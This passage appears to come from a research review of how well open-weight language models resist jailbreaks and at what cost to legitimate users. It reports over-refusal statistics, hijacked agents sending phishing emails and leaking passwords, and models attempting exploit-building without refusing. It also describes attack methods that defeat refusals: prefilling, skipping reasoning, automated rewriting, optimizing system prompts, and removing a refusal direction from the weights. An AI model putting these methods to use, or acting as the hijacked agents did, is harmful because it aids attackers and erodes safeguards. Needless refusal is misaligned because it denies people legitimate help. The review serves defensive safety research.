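| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The average success rate was 13.1% for single prompts and 64.2% for conversations. The highest rate in the study, 92.78%, was for conversations with Mistral Large 2, a model from July 2024. Comparing that maximum with the 13.1% average for single prompts exaggerates the effect of conversation. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures give ratios between 1.7 and 8.5.

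The release dates don't explain the ranking. DeepSeek V3.1 came out eight months after Microsoft's Phi-4 and failed much more often. Chang and colleagues credit Google's safety training for Gemma 3 1B's low failure rate, but a model with only 1 billion parameters may sometimes be too weak to produce what the attacker wants.

Part of the increase may come from giving the attacker more chances. If each message had an independent 13.1% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed about 63% of the time (1 − 0.869^7), which is almost exactly the average for conversations. The same calculation gives 37% for gpt-oss-20b, close to the measured 39.7%. For Qwen3-32B it gives 61%, well below the measured 86.2%, so conversation seems to have weakened that model's refusals more than repetition alone would explain. This is only a rough check, because messages in a conversation aren't independent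 and the single prompts asked for different things.

In *Proprietary Problems*, published on 27 May 2026, Conley and Chang report a similar study of 15 closed models. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in conversations across all 15. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations. The highest conversation rate was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, and turning reasoning on lowered it to 43.5%. The 15 conversation rates average 27.5%, with a median of 16.2%, so the maximum is even less typical here than in the study of open models.

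Conversation helped attackers against some models but not others. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single prompts and 7.9% of conversational attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversational attacks. These results support Conley and Chang's conclusion that resistance to single prompts doesn't reliably predict resistance in conversation. They also show little sign of steady progress between releases of closed models, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed in conversation slightly more often than Opus 4.5 did.

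Closed models may well be safer on average than open ones, but comparing their averages of 27.5% and 64.2% can't show by how much. The studies used different prompts and seem to have counted success differently. The 2025 study judged whether the attacker achieved the goal of the conversation, while the 2026 study counted individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation. If an attacker makes five attacks in one conversation and only the last one works, the success rate is 100% by the first method and 20% by the second. The closed models were also mostly newer.

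### Reachable headroom in one comparison

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B make a fairer comparison. Both are open-weight models from 2026 and they are similar in size. Galisai and colleagues gave them the same rewritten prompts and judged them in the same way. Gemma failed on 68.4% of the prompts and Qwen on 29.3%, so

headroom for Gemma = 68.4 − 0 = 68.4 points

reachable headroom = 68.4 − 29.3 = 39.1 points

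Qwen's failure rate was 29.3%, which is 57% lower than Gemma's. The remaining failures might also be avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only 9.2% of the prompts, but it is a closed model, so filters may have helped.

The result for the same two models is different on the known attacks in *aiXamine*. Averaged over the three tests, Gemma's failure rate was 26.4% and Qwen's was 0.5%. Gemma could therefore cut its failure rate by 25.9 points, or 98%, by matching Qwen. If the response limit inflated Qwen's score, the achievable reduction is smaller. But it makes sense that developers know how to stop almost all the attacks they have already seen and a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

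These sums count as reachable headroom only if Qwen didn't get its advantage by refusing too many legitimate requests. On the four tests of this in *aiXamine*, Gemma averaged 85.3 and Qwen 79.6, where 100 means that a model answered every legitimate request properly. Most of the difference comes from one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, on which Gemma scored 61.0 and Qwen 43.2. Some of Qwen's robustness therefore comes with worse handling of legitimate requests, but the 5.7-point difference on those requests seems too small to account for the 39.1-point difference on harmful ones.

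A stricter rule would allow no loss on legitimate requests. Under that rule, the open-weight models on *aiXamine*'s extended leaderboard provide no evidence that Gemma 4 could do better, because every one that answered legitimate requests at least as well was easier to jailbreak. GPT-5-mini beat Gemma 4 on both measures, scoring 16.6 points higher on jailbreak resistance. So some improvement against known attacks is probably possible even under the strict rule, but the evidence comes from a closed model. How much improvement is possible depends heavily on how much inconvenience to legitimate users one will accept.

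### Filters on one side of the comparison

Comparisons between open and closed models often don't separate the quality of refusal training from the effect of filters around the model. In its July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI left the closed models' filters on, including any classifiers the developers had added for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers with no filters. Deniz and colleagues also left the closed models' filters on.

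Testing closed models with their filters on and open models without any is a sensible way to measure what attackers face in practice, since they can't switch off a closed model's filters and don't need to add any to a model they host, but it is a poor way to find out which developer trains better refusals. Suppose an open and a closed model would each give harmful answers to 20% of requests without filters, and the closed model's filter blocks three-quarters of those answers. The closed model then fails on 5% of requests and the open one on 20%, even though their refusal training is equally good.

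Testers could separate the effect of training from the effect of filters by running the closed models with their filters off. CAISI already did this to measure capabilities for the same report, using versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It didn't report jailbreak results for those versions. Such results would show how much of the closed models' lead open-weight developers could hope to match through training.

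Hosting can affect test results for open-weight models too. CAISI warned that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results, especially for safeguards. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's service, so it and CAISI didn't test quite the same product.

### Agents and tasks that need no jailbreak

Open-weight models have made some progress against agent hijacking through hidden instructions. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

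GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack in the July 2026 tests, which used four malicious tasks and hid the attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. Against attacks tailored to each model, it withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The tailored attacks covered only one task and one delivery method, so this ranking is tentative.

This progress does not extend to hacking tasks that don't state a malicious purpose. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on ten tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, the model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 had refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it refused none of these tasks. No jailbreak was needed, so even perfect resistance to jailbreaks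 would not have changed the result.

The joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment of Kimi K3 found the same problem in a more capable model. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

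These figures don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The best American models also got much further, reaching step 28.5 on average. UK AISI / CAISI were measuring the model's abilities, so they didn't test how it responds to openly criminal requests or jailbreaks. But a model that can sometimes complete such an attack and doesn't refuse to try is a bigger concern than a weaker model with the same gap in its refusals. In this respect, newer open-weight models may be getting more dangerous even as they get harder to jailbreak.

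Refusing all such tasks wouldn't be a good solution, because security researchers build exploits to show that a flaw is serious. The developer of a closed model can make exceptions for users it has checked, but the developer of an open-weight model has to choose one rule for everyone who downloads it.

### Attackers who face more resistance

Newer open-weight models have improved most clearly against people who copy a published jailbreak and try it once. Qwen3.5, gpt-oss and GLM-5.2 would probably stop most of these people, at least on hacking and other openly criminal requests, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro would not. As in the study by Li and colleagues, a model's resistance depends more on its developer than on its release date.

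Models refuse less often when an attacker has another model rewrite the request. Galisai and colleagues automated this process, so the attack needs little skill once someone has written the instructions. It still worked on nearly three in ten requests to Qwen3.5-27B and on about three in four to several other open-weight models. An attacker could also rewrite each request several times, which the benchmark did not measure.

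Cisco's long-conversation results include no open-weight models newer than 2025, so they don't show whether the 2026 models are better or worse. GLM-5.2's resistance to 30 public jailbreaks is only weak evidence that it would hold up over ten messages, because single-prompt results predicted conversation results poorly among closed models.

People who run the models themselves have probably been hindered least by the newer models' safeguards, because they can still write the opening of the model's answer or edit the weights to remove its refusals.

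## Whether training, reasoning or scale can make refusals hold

To make refusals withstand adversarial prompts, developers can change the training, have the model reason about a request before answering, or build a larger model in the hope that its refusals also improve. People who blame the failures on unfinished safety work expect some of these methods to succeed, while those who think refusal training can only achieve so much expect a persistent attacker to get past all of them.

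The evidence is easy to misread because a remedy can lower an attack success rate in two ways. It can make working prompts harder to find, so that the attacker needs more attempts, skill or computing power, or it can remove the failure, so that no practical search finds a working prompt. If training lowers an attack's chance of success from 10% to 0.1% per attempt, a test with one attempt per request would show a 99% improvement, but the attacker would still succeed after about 1,000 attempts on average, instead of ten. A monitored service might well ban someone who sent 1,000 suspicious requests, but an attacker running the model on their own machine could make that many attempts in 33 minutes, at two seconds per answer.

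*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how hard a model is to break by counting the computation an attack needs to reach a set level of success. In one comparison, attacks succeeded about equally often against differently trained versions of a model, but the version trained with reinforcement learning took about 11 trillion more arithmetic operations to break. A high-end graphics processor can do that many in under a second.

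Tests with fixed prompts can't show whether refusals would hold against an attacker who keeps revising the prompt. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) took three programs that people use to improve prompts for ordinary tasks and set them to make models' answers more dangerous. The programs rewrote only the system message, which anyone who hosts an open-weight model controls. GPT-5.1 rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). Under the most effective program, the average rating rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers checked only 25 ratings by hand, and because the programs were optimizing for GPT-5.1's ratings, some of the rise may reflect quirks in how it rates answers, though a rise as large as Qwen's is hard to attribute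 to those quirks alone.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The best reason to distrust reported gains is a retest of 12 published defences by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). They adapted their attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

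Only two of the 12 defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks. One, RPO, adds automatically optimized protective text to the prompt, and two kinds of adaptive attack got past it 96% and 98% of the time. The other, circuit breaking, failed on every request.

The remaining ten defences protect against prompt injection. Attacks on a model trained to ignore injected instructions succeeded 2% of the time on the usual fixed test and 96% of the time in the retest. For two methods that mark or repeat the user's real instructions, the attack success rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%. Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. MELON, which runs an agent twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95% of the time against one who knew how it worked.

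Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample resources. The automated attacker used against the two jailbreak defences made 160 attempts at each request, in 32 separate runs of five, and learned from the results. It also received a description of the defence it faced. To test the prompt-injection defences, the team ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants collectively succeeded in every scenario in a shared set, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

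The retest shows that none of the 12 defences removed the failure, but it wasn't designed to measure how much harder each one made an attack. That gap would be serious for a closed service, and Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. It matters less for an open-weight model, since 160 unmonitored attempts cost almost nothing.

Nasr and colleagues blame the failure of the trained defences on training against a fixed or weak set of attacks, which teaches a model to resist little beyond that set. They point to one exception in image recognition, where training that searches for new attacks at every step has made models robust, at least against the kinds of attack it searches for. Several newer methods try something similar with language models.

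### Making the model treat a disguised request like a plain one

When a model's refusal depends on the first few words of its answer, the obvious remedy is to train it to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues, who diagnosed the problem, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of this, and prefilling then worked much less often. Nasr and colleagues didn't include this method in their retest. Until someone tests it against stronger attacks, we can say only that it makes one class of attack harder.

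Models usually refuse a harmful request when someone makes it plainly, and consistency training extends this behavior to disguised requests. The developer pairs each plain request with a disguised version and trains the model to treat the disguised version the same way, using the model's own response to the plain request as the target.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this with the model's activations. A frozen copy of the model reads the plain request, and the copy in training reads the disguised one. The two prompts usually share only their last few tokens, about six, which belong to the chat format and come just before the model starts to reason or answer. Training reduces

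loss = sum over layers and shared tokens of (activation for the disguised request − activation for the plain request)²

so that the model is in nearly the same internal state when it begins to respond, whichever version it has read. A second term keeps its activations on harmless requests close to what they were. Each model needed only about 100 pairs of harmful requests and 100 harmless instructions.

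The researchers tested five reasoning models, the largest being gpt-oss-20b. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of them. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it whenever it obtained a harmful answer. This attacker succeeded almost every time against the original models. Consistency training lowered its success rate on gpt-oss-20b from 94% to 1%.

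Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, applied the same idea to the model's output. At each step, the model answers the disguised request. A frozen copy then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words in reply to the plain request. For each token, training reduces

ln P_model(token | disguised request) − ln P_copy(token | plain request)

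where both probabilities also take the earlier words of the answer into account. If the model gives a cooperative first word a probability of 0.5 and the copy gives it 0.001, the difference is ln 500, or about 6.2, and training pushes hard against that word. If both give it 0.5, the difference is zero. This suggests a possible weakness. A copy whose own refusals are shallow would also tend to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, so it would offer little correction after the opening. The method may therefore do less against prefilling than against disguised requests.

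Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b before and after a new version of consistency training, using 100 requests kept out of that training. Fixed jailbreaks succeeded on 32% to 38% of requests before training and on 0% to 1% afterwards. An attacker trained against each model succeeded on an average of 97% of requests before training and on close to none afterwards. With 100 requests, even a perfect score only rules out failure rates above about 3%. An older version of consistency training, which uses stored answers, did worse, but the paper gives conflicting figures for how much worse. It also reduced gpt-oss-20b to single-digit scores on three tests of general ability, while the new version preserved far more of the model's ability, though not all of it.

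These results best support the view that developers have left work undone. The Huawei study had ranked gpt-oss-20b the safest of its 32 models, yet a small amount of extra training removed nearly every failure that a persistent automated attack could find. If the same training worked on a frontier model, developers could close much of the gap with modest effort.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The two papers share some researchers, who built both the defences and the attackers, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked excellent in their inventors' tests. The attacking model had only 7 billion parameters. Its disguises were in ordinary language, like those in the training pairs, so the tests don't show much about how the defences handle encodings or unreadable strings. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers might still succeed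 by using the weights to calculate better prompts, which anyone can do with an open-weight model.

Shah and colleagues' results for prompt injection were weaker. An adaptive attacker trained on the defended gpt-oss-20b still succeeded 37.0% of the time, and no version of consistency training held up on a small Gemma 4 model. The tests also show that fixed prompts can make the weaker defence look stronger. On one fixed set, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate was 4.4% with the older method and 29.6% with the newer one. Under the adaptive attacker, the older method had the higher rate, at 57.4%.

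Consistency training also can't make a model refuse a disguised request more reliably than it refuses the plain one. Han and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which exists because the student can learn only if the teacher behaves correctly. The method therefore wouldn't stop GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from attempting the exploit-building tasks that they attempted without a jailbreak.

Someone who controls the weights can probably undo the defence as well. Shah and colleagues found that their training shifts the activations roughly along a single direction. When they subtracted a large enough multiple of that direction from the defended Qwen3-8B, the model again complied with most jailbreaks. Consistency training has come close to removing one class of failure in models of up to about 20 billion parameters when attackers can only write prompts, but it is at most a small obstacle to attackers who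 can change the weights.

### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed set of 100 disguises will eventually become outdated, so other researchers keep generating new attacks while they train the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Its attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against an unchanging defender.

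In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that the attacker and defender need to be separate models, because a model that can write good attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender. They also object to giving the attacker a point whenever the defender loses one. Under that rule, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer.

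Their method, AdvGame, has the attacker rewrite a harmful or harmless request, without changing its meaning, so that the defender mistakes it for the other kind. The attacker does well if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The defender does well if it helps with the harmless request and answers the harmful one with safe, related information, which gives it a reason not to refuse everything. A judge compares pairs of answers because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at grading one.

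At Meta, Paulus and colleagues trained each model for at most 48 hours on 16 processors. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training. TAP is an automated rewriting attack like PAIR, and GCG searches for an adversarial string.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks from HarmBench | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
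| Fixed jailbreaks from the DAN collection | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

The method prevented most failures under PAIR and TAP and did much better than Self-RedTeam in the same tests. PAIR still succeeded on 37.2% of requests to the Qwen model trained with Self-RedTeam. Llama improved only slightly on the DAN collection, which is odd because these are fixed prompts that the attacker doesn't revise. Part of Llama's improvement elsewhere came from refusing more requests of all kinds. On one set of harmless requests, the share it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Qwen's results are more convincing because its share fell only from 100% to 94.4%.

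GCG still worked about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues left unreadable strings like GCG's out of the training because a separate filter can spot such improbable text. That's reasonable for a company running its own service, but someone who runs the model at home won't install the filter.

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame against PAIR, TAP and GCG at their default settings, and designed no attack specifically to beat it. Nasr and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation, in which defences face only standard automated attacks with modest budgets. A stronger attacker would therefore probably succeed more often than in these tests. AdvGame has made two small models harder to attack, but some attacks still succeed.

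Competition between the two models may also matter less than it seems. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the Qwen model's failure rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, though it nearly doubled on another set, from 8.5% to 16.6%. To keep training stable, the method normally generates its training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights. Using the latest weights instead had a larger effect, raising the two rates to 19.9% and 49.5%.

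*DACE* (2026) describes two ways in which joint training can go wrong. The attacker can settle on a few strategies that work and stop exploring, and the defender can lose its resistance to earlier attacks while it learns to stop new ones. The second problem has a simple measure:

forgetting = average over earlier attacks of (success rate now − success rate then)

If an old attack succeeded 5% of the time after the defender had learned to resist it and succeeds 30% of the time later in training, forgetting for that attack is 25 percentage points. *DACE* builds on *MAGIC* (2026), which also trains an attacker and a defender together. *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and keeps mixing old attacks into the defender's training. Forgetting could be one reason DeepSeek-V4-Pro was vulnerable to a jailbreak written for its predecessor, though DeepSeek may never have trained against that jailbreak.

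These experiments all used small or medium-sized models, so it isn't clear how well the methods would work on a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A larger model has more skills for an attacker to exploit, but it may also need fewer examples to learn what the training is meant to teach. Most of the evidence on frontier models is about closed ones. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of prompt injection, as measured by developers, has fallen slightly over successive releases, but that attackers with ten tries still succeed about half the time. Successful attacks therefore seem to be slowly taking more effort.

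### Reasoning over a safety policy

A model that reasons before it answers may notice the real purpose of a disguised request. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, trains the model to check the request against a written policy as it reasons. The gains can be large. In the Huawei study, the strong prefilled text never worked on AdvBench requests to gpt-oss-120b when the model reasoned first.

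OpenAI also reported in early 2025 that letting its o1 models reason for longer made many attacks less successful, even without training against those attacks. The success rate often fell towards zero as the models used more inference-time compute (the computation used while answering), though there were important exceptions. If the general pattern held for open-weight models, users could make a model safer by letting it think for longer, but the people who most need to be stopped would have no reason to do so.

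Reasoning over a policy hasn't protected models well against attackers who adapt. Before Shah and colleagues added their defence, an adaptive attacker broke gpt-oss-20b 94% of the time, despite the model's deliberative alignment. Han and colleagues found that fixed jailbreaks succeeded against the same model 36% of the time. However, they ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have made it look weaker than it is.

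Shah and colleagues also cite several ways reasoning can backfire. Some models correctly identify a request as harmful early in their reasoning, then gradually come to treat it as acceptable. Some attacks imitate the model's own safety reasoning, and others draw the model into reasoning so long that it becomes less likely to refuse. This last finding, that more reasoning can make a model less safe, is in tension with OpenAI's. They could both be true, because extra reasoning gives a model more time to recognise a problem but also gives an attacker more text to influence. This might help explain why reasoning roughly halved the success of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast but nearly tripled the success of Korean adversarial prompts against A.X K2.

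Shah and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker completely controls a model's reasoning. They took reasoning in which an undefended model had decided to comply with a harmful request, placed it inside defended models as if it were their own, and let each model write only the final answer. Models trained to imitate safe reasoning and safe answers often continued from the planted reasoning and complied. Models trained on activations tended to refuse anyway, probably because that training acts on the moment before reasoning begins.

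The distinction matters for open-weight models because anyone running one can write its reasoning for it or skip the reasoning. In FAR.AI's prefilling study, gpt-oss-120b resisted attacks fairly well while it reasoned but failed on every request when the attacker made it skip its reasoning. Reasoning therefore makes attacks harder for people who use a model through someone else's service, but people who host the model themselves can largely bypass this protection.

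### What larger models change

Wei and colleagues predicted that refusals would get worse as models grew, even though a larger model should be better at recognizing disguised requests. FAR.AI found that size gave no protection against prefilling. The broadest new evidence is about what models write when their refusals fail.

In *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models in 13 families. They gave the models routine-looking technical tasks rather than adversarial prompts. A model could complete each task only by writing harmful text, and the researchers checked that each output had the right format and was long enough. Every model produced harmful text in all 15 main categories. Some tasks resembled software testing, which can legitimately require harmful examples, so not every output is a clear failure of judgement, though someone could still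 misuse the text.

Ma and colleagues scored each model's harmfulness from 0 to 1. Half of the score came from the StrongREJECT judge and half from how often GPT-4o-mini rated the model's outputs as more harmful than those of other models. They also scored the diversity of the outputs by combining how varied the wording was, how much the meaning differed and how many topics were covered. They compared both scores with the models' positions on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

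More capable models produced more diverse harmful text. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.018), and one this strong would appear only about 2% of the time if capability and diversity were unrelated. The correlation between capability and harmfulness was 0.35 (p = 0.149), which is too weak to rule out chance, but Ma and colleagues conclude that both diversity and harmfulness grow with capability. The p-values are consistent with a sample of about 18 models. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7 for harmfulness and from about 0.1 to 0.8 for diversity. Because these ranges mostly overlap, the data also don't show that capability correlates more strongly with diversity than with harmfulness.

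Comparisons within one model family are cleaner. The first two models below are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters used per token | "Effi." | Harmfulness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122 billion | 10 billion | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 35 billion | 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
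| 9 billion | 9 billion | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Diversity mostly rises with size. Harmfulness jumps between 9 billion and 27 billion parameters and then stays about the same. Ma and colleagues suggest that harmfulness depends on how many parameters a model uses per token, but this doesn't fit their figures very well. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion per token and still scored much higher than the 9-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters.

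Ma and colleagues don't explain the "Effi." column where they present these results or describe their method. It might be the share of a model's work that passed the format checks, which would explain why the smallest model did so badly. The column shouldn't be read as an attack success rate.

The harmfulness scores are consistent with Qwen3.5's near-perfect resistance to known jailbreaks in *aiXamine*, because the two tests measure different things. *aiXamine* records how often a model complies, while *HarmProfile* scores only the harmful text it produces. Suppose model A refuses 99 requests out of 100 and gives one very dangerous answer, which scores 0.9. Model B refuses 50 and gives 50 mildly harmful answers, which score 0.3 each. Model A does far better than B when the test counts refusals, but far worse when it scores only the harmful answers. The situations also differ, because developers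 can train a model to recognise published jailbreaks, whereas a routine-looking task doesn't contain one.

For the same reason, *HarmProfile* can't show whether larger models refuse less often. It does suggest that refusal training has to cover a wider range of harmful output as models improve. Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 pieces of hate speech, and by about the 3,000th it had mostly stopped finding new topics. They then gave it 100 topics it hadn't raised, and it wrote about every one. A developer who collected those outputs and trained the model to refuse them would have had no examples of the other 100 topics, and would have had to rely on the refusals carrying over to them.

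## What stronger refusal costs legitimate users

Refusals that carry over to new harmful topics can also carry over to harmless requests that resemble them. A model that refused everything would have a failure rate of zero, so the failure rate alone can't show how much room for improvement remains.

### Tests of over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that has learned to refuse questions about killing may refuse this one too.

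XSTest, from 2023, is a set of 450 prompts built around misunderstandings of this kind, including those over words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that look similar. The unsafe prompts show whether a model does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes a similar set, XSB, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. The researchers made some of the unsafe prompts by removing or changing whatever made a safe prompt harmless, and they marked the words most likely to cause a refusal.

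OR-Bench tests a model's judgement more than its reading comprehension. Its requests fall into ten sensitive categories, such as deception, harassment, self-harm and violence, and are close to ones a model should refuse, but still acceptable. People could reasonably disagree about some of them, so refusing an OR-Bench request is less clearly a mistake than refusing to help the programmer.

### Results for 121 models

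In *aiXamine*, Deniz and colleagues average each model's scores, out of 100, on XSTest, OR-Bench and two other sets of mostly harmless requests, OKTest and WildGuard. The table shows this average for seven models, along with their scores for safety and jailbreak resistance. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Ordinary safety tests | Known jailbreaks | XSTest | OR-Bench | Average of four over-refusal tests |
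|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.1 | 47.8 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97.4 | 51.8 | 92.4 | 77.2 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 | 99.0 | 56.8 | 89.6 | 62.0 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.4 | 73.6 | 92.2 | 61.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.5 | 91.3 | 43.2 | 79.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 14.8 | 72.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.3 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 20.3 | 67.2 |

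Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest on the ordinary safety tests, at 99.3, but Deniz and colleagues point out that it refused about one in three benign requests. Those requests were chosen because models tend to refuse them, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals. The refusal rate also depends heavily on OR-Bench; on XSTest alone, Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as the other models.

XSTest hardly separates these models. Gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 score the same on it, but on OR-Bench gpt-oss-120b handled about 15% of the requests properly and Gemma 4 handled 61%. A developer who reported only XSTest could make a very cautious model look well balanced.

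Claude 3.5 Haiku's caution doesn't seem to have been necessary for its safety score, since Microsoft's Phi-4 scored almost as high on the safety tests and made fewer than half as many errors on the over-refusal tests. The caution didn't make the model especially robust either, since the automated rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 59% of requests.

Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to −0.20. Deniz and colleagues call this a safety tax and conclude that it forces developers to choose between protection and usefulness. The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because differences in one score account for only about 15% of the variation in the other, so some developers could do much better than others on both. For the ordinary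 safety tests, the correlation was weaker, at −0.22.

How often models refuse legitimate requests also varies by subject. On one over-refusal test, a model's best and worst categories were 41 points apart on average. A model with a respectable overall score may still refuse many requests from people who work on one sensitive topic.

### Requests whose harm depends on purpose

Often no one can tell from a request whether it is harmless, though tests of over-refusal assume that someone can. A teacher and a recruiter for an extremist group might both ask how such groups approach teenagers. A security researcher and a criminal might both want the kind of exploit that GLM-5.2 agreed to build in every one of CAISI's tasks.

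The model receives only text, so it can't verify a user's claim to be a researcher. Attackers will make that claim if it gets their requests answered. But a model that disregards such claims has to treat the teacher and the recruiter the same way, so it either refuses the teacher or helps the recruiter.

In July 2026, the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot study of how much a user's stated purpose affects a model's answer. It put questions based on real terrorist uses of AI to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and collected almost 2,500 responses. Each question had three versions requesting the same technical content. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no harmful purpose, and one claimed a benign purpose such as research. The testers asked each question once, without a jailbreak or follow-up.

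DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that 32% of responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would easily find. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports that models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research, a difference far too large to be chance. The announcement gives no figure for requests with no stated purpose, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from leaving out the harmful purpose and how much from claiming to be doing research.

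The 17% is more worrying in one respect, because these users had told the model that they meant harm. The increase to 42% is harder to interpret. A model that gives bomb-making instructions because someone claims to be a researcher has failed, but for less dangerous questions, a developer may want the model to answer more often when someone gives a legitimate reason.

Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Many people ask about knives and firearms for ordinary reasons, so it may be reasonable for a model to answer some of those questions. Ordinary reasons to ask about improvised chemical weapons are hard to think of, and the low refusal rate for them suggests that developers trained models mainly to refuse the most recognisable threats.

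### Limits of the pilot

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because a real attacker could rephrase a question or keep asking. The pilot was only in English and covered 26 of 151 types of terrorist misuse. But the overall averages include two open-weight models that other people had altered to remove their refusals. If all the models received the same number of questions and all the altered models' compliance counted as meaningful help, the average for the other 25 would be about 27%, not 32%.

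The ranking of models is less certain than the averages. Each model gave only about 90 answers, so a model that helped 30% of the time would have a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, were safest. Apart from the altered models, two Mistral models did worst. The gap between the top and the bottom is probably real, but small differences in the middle may be due to chance.

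The pilot included no comparison set of legitimate questions, which is the more serious limit for judging room for improvement. A model that refused everything would therefore have ranked first. Falcon3 may have ranked high because it judges requests well or because it tends to refuse anything that mentions a weapon, and readers can't tell which from the published results.

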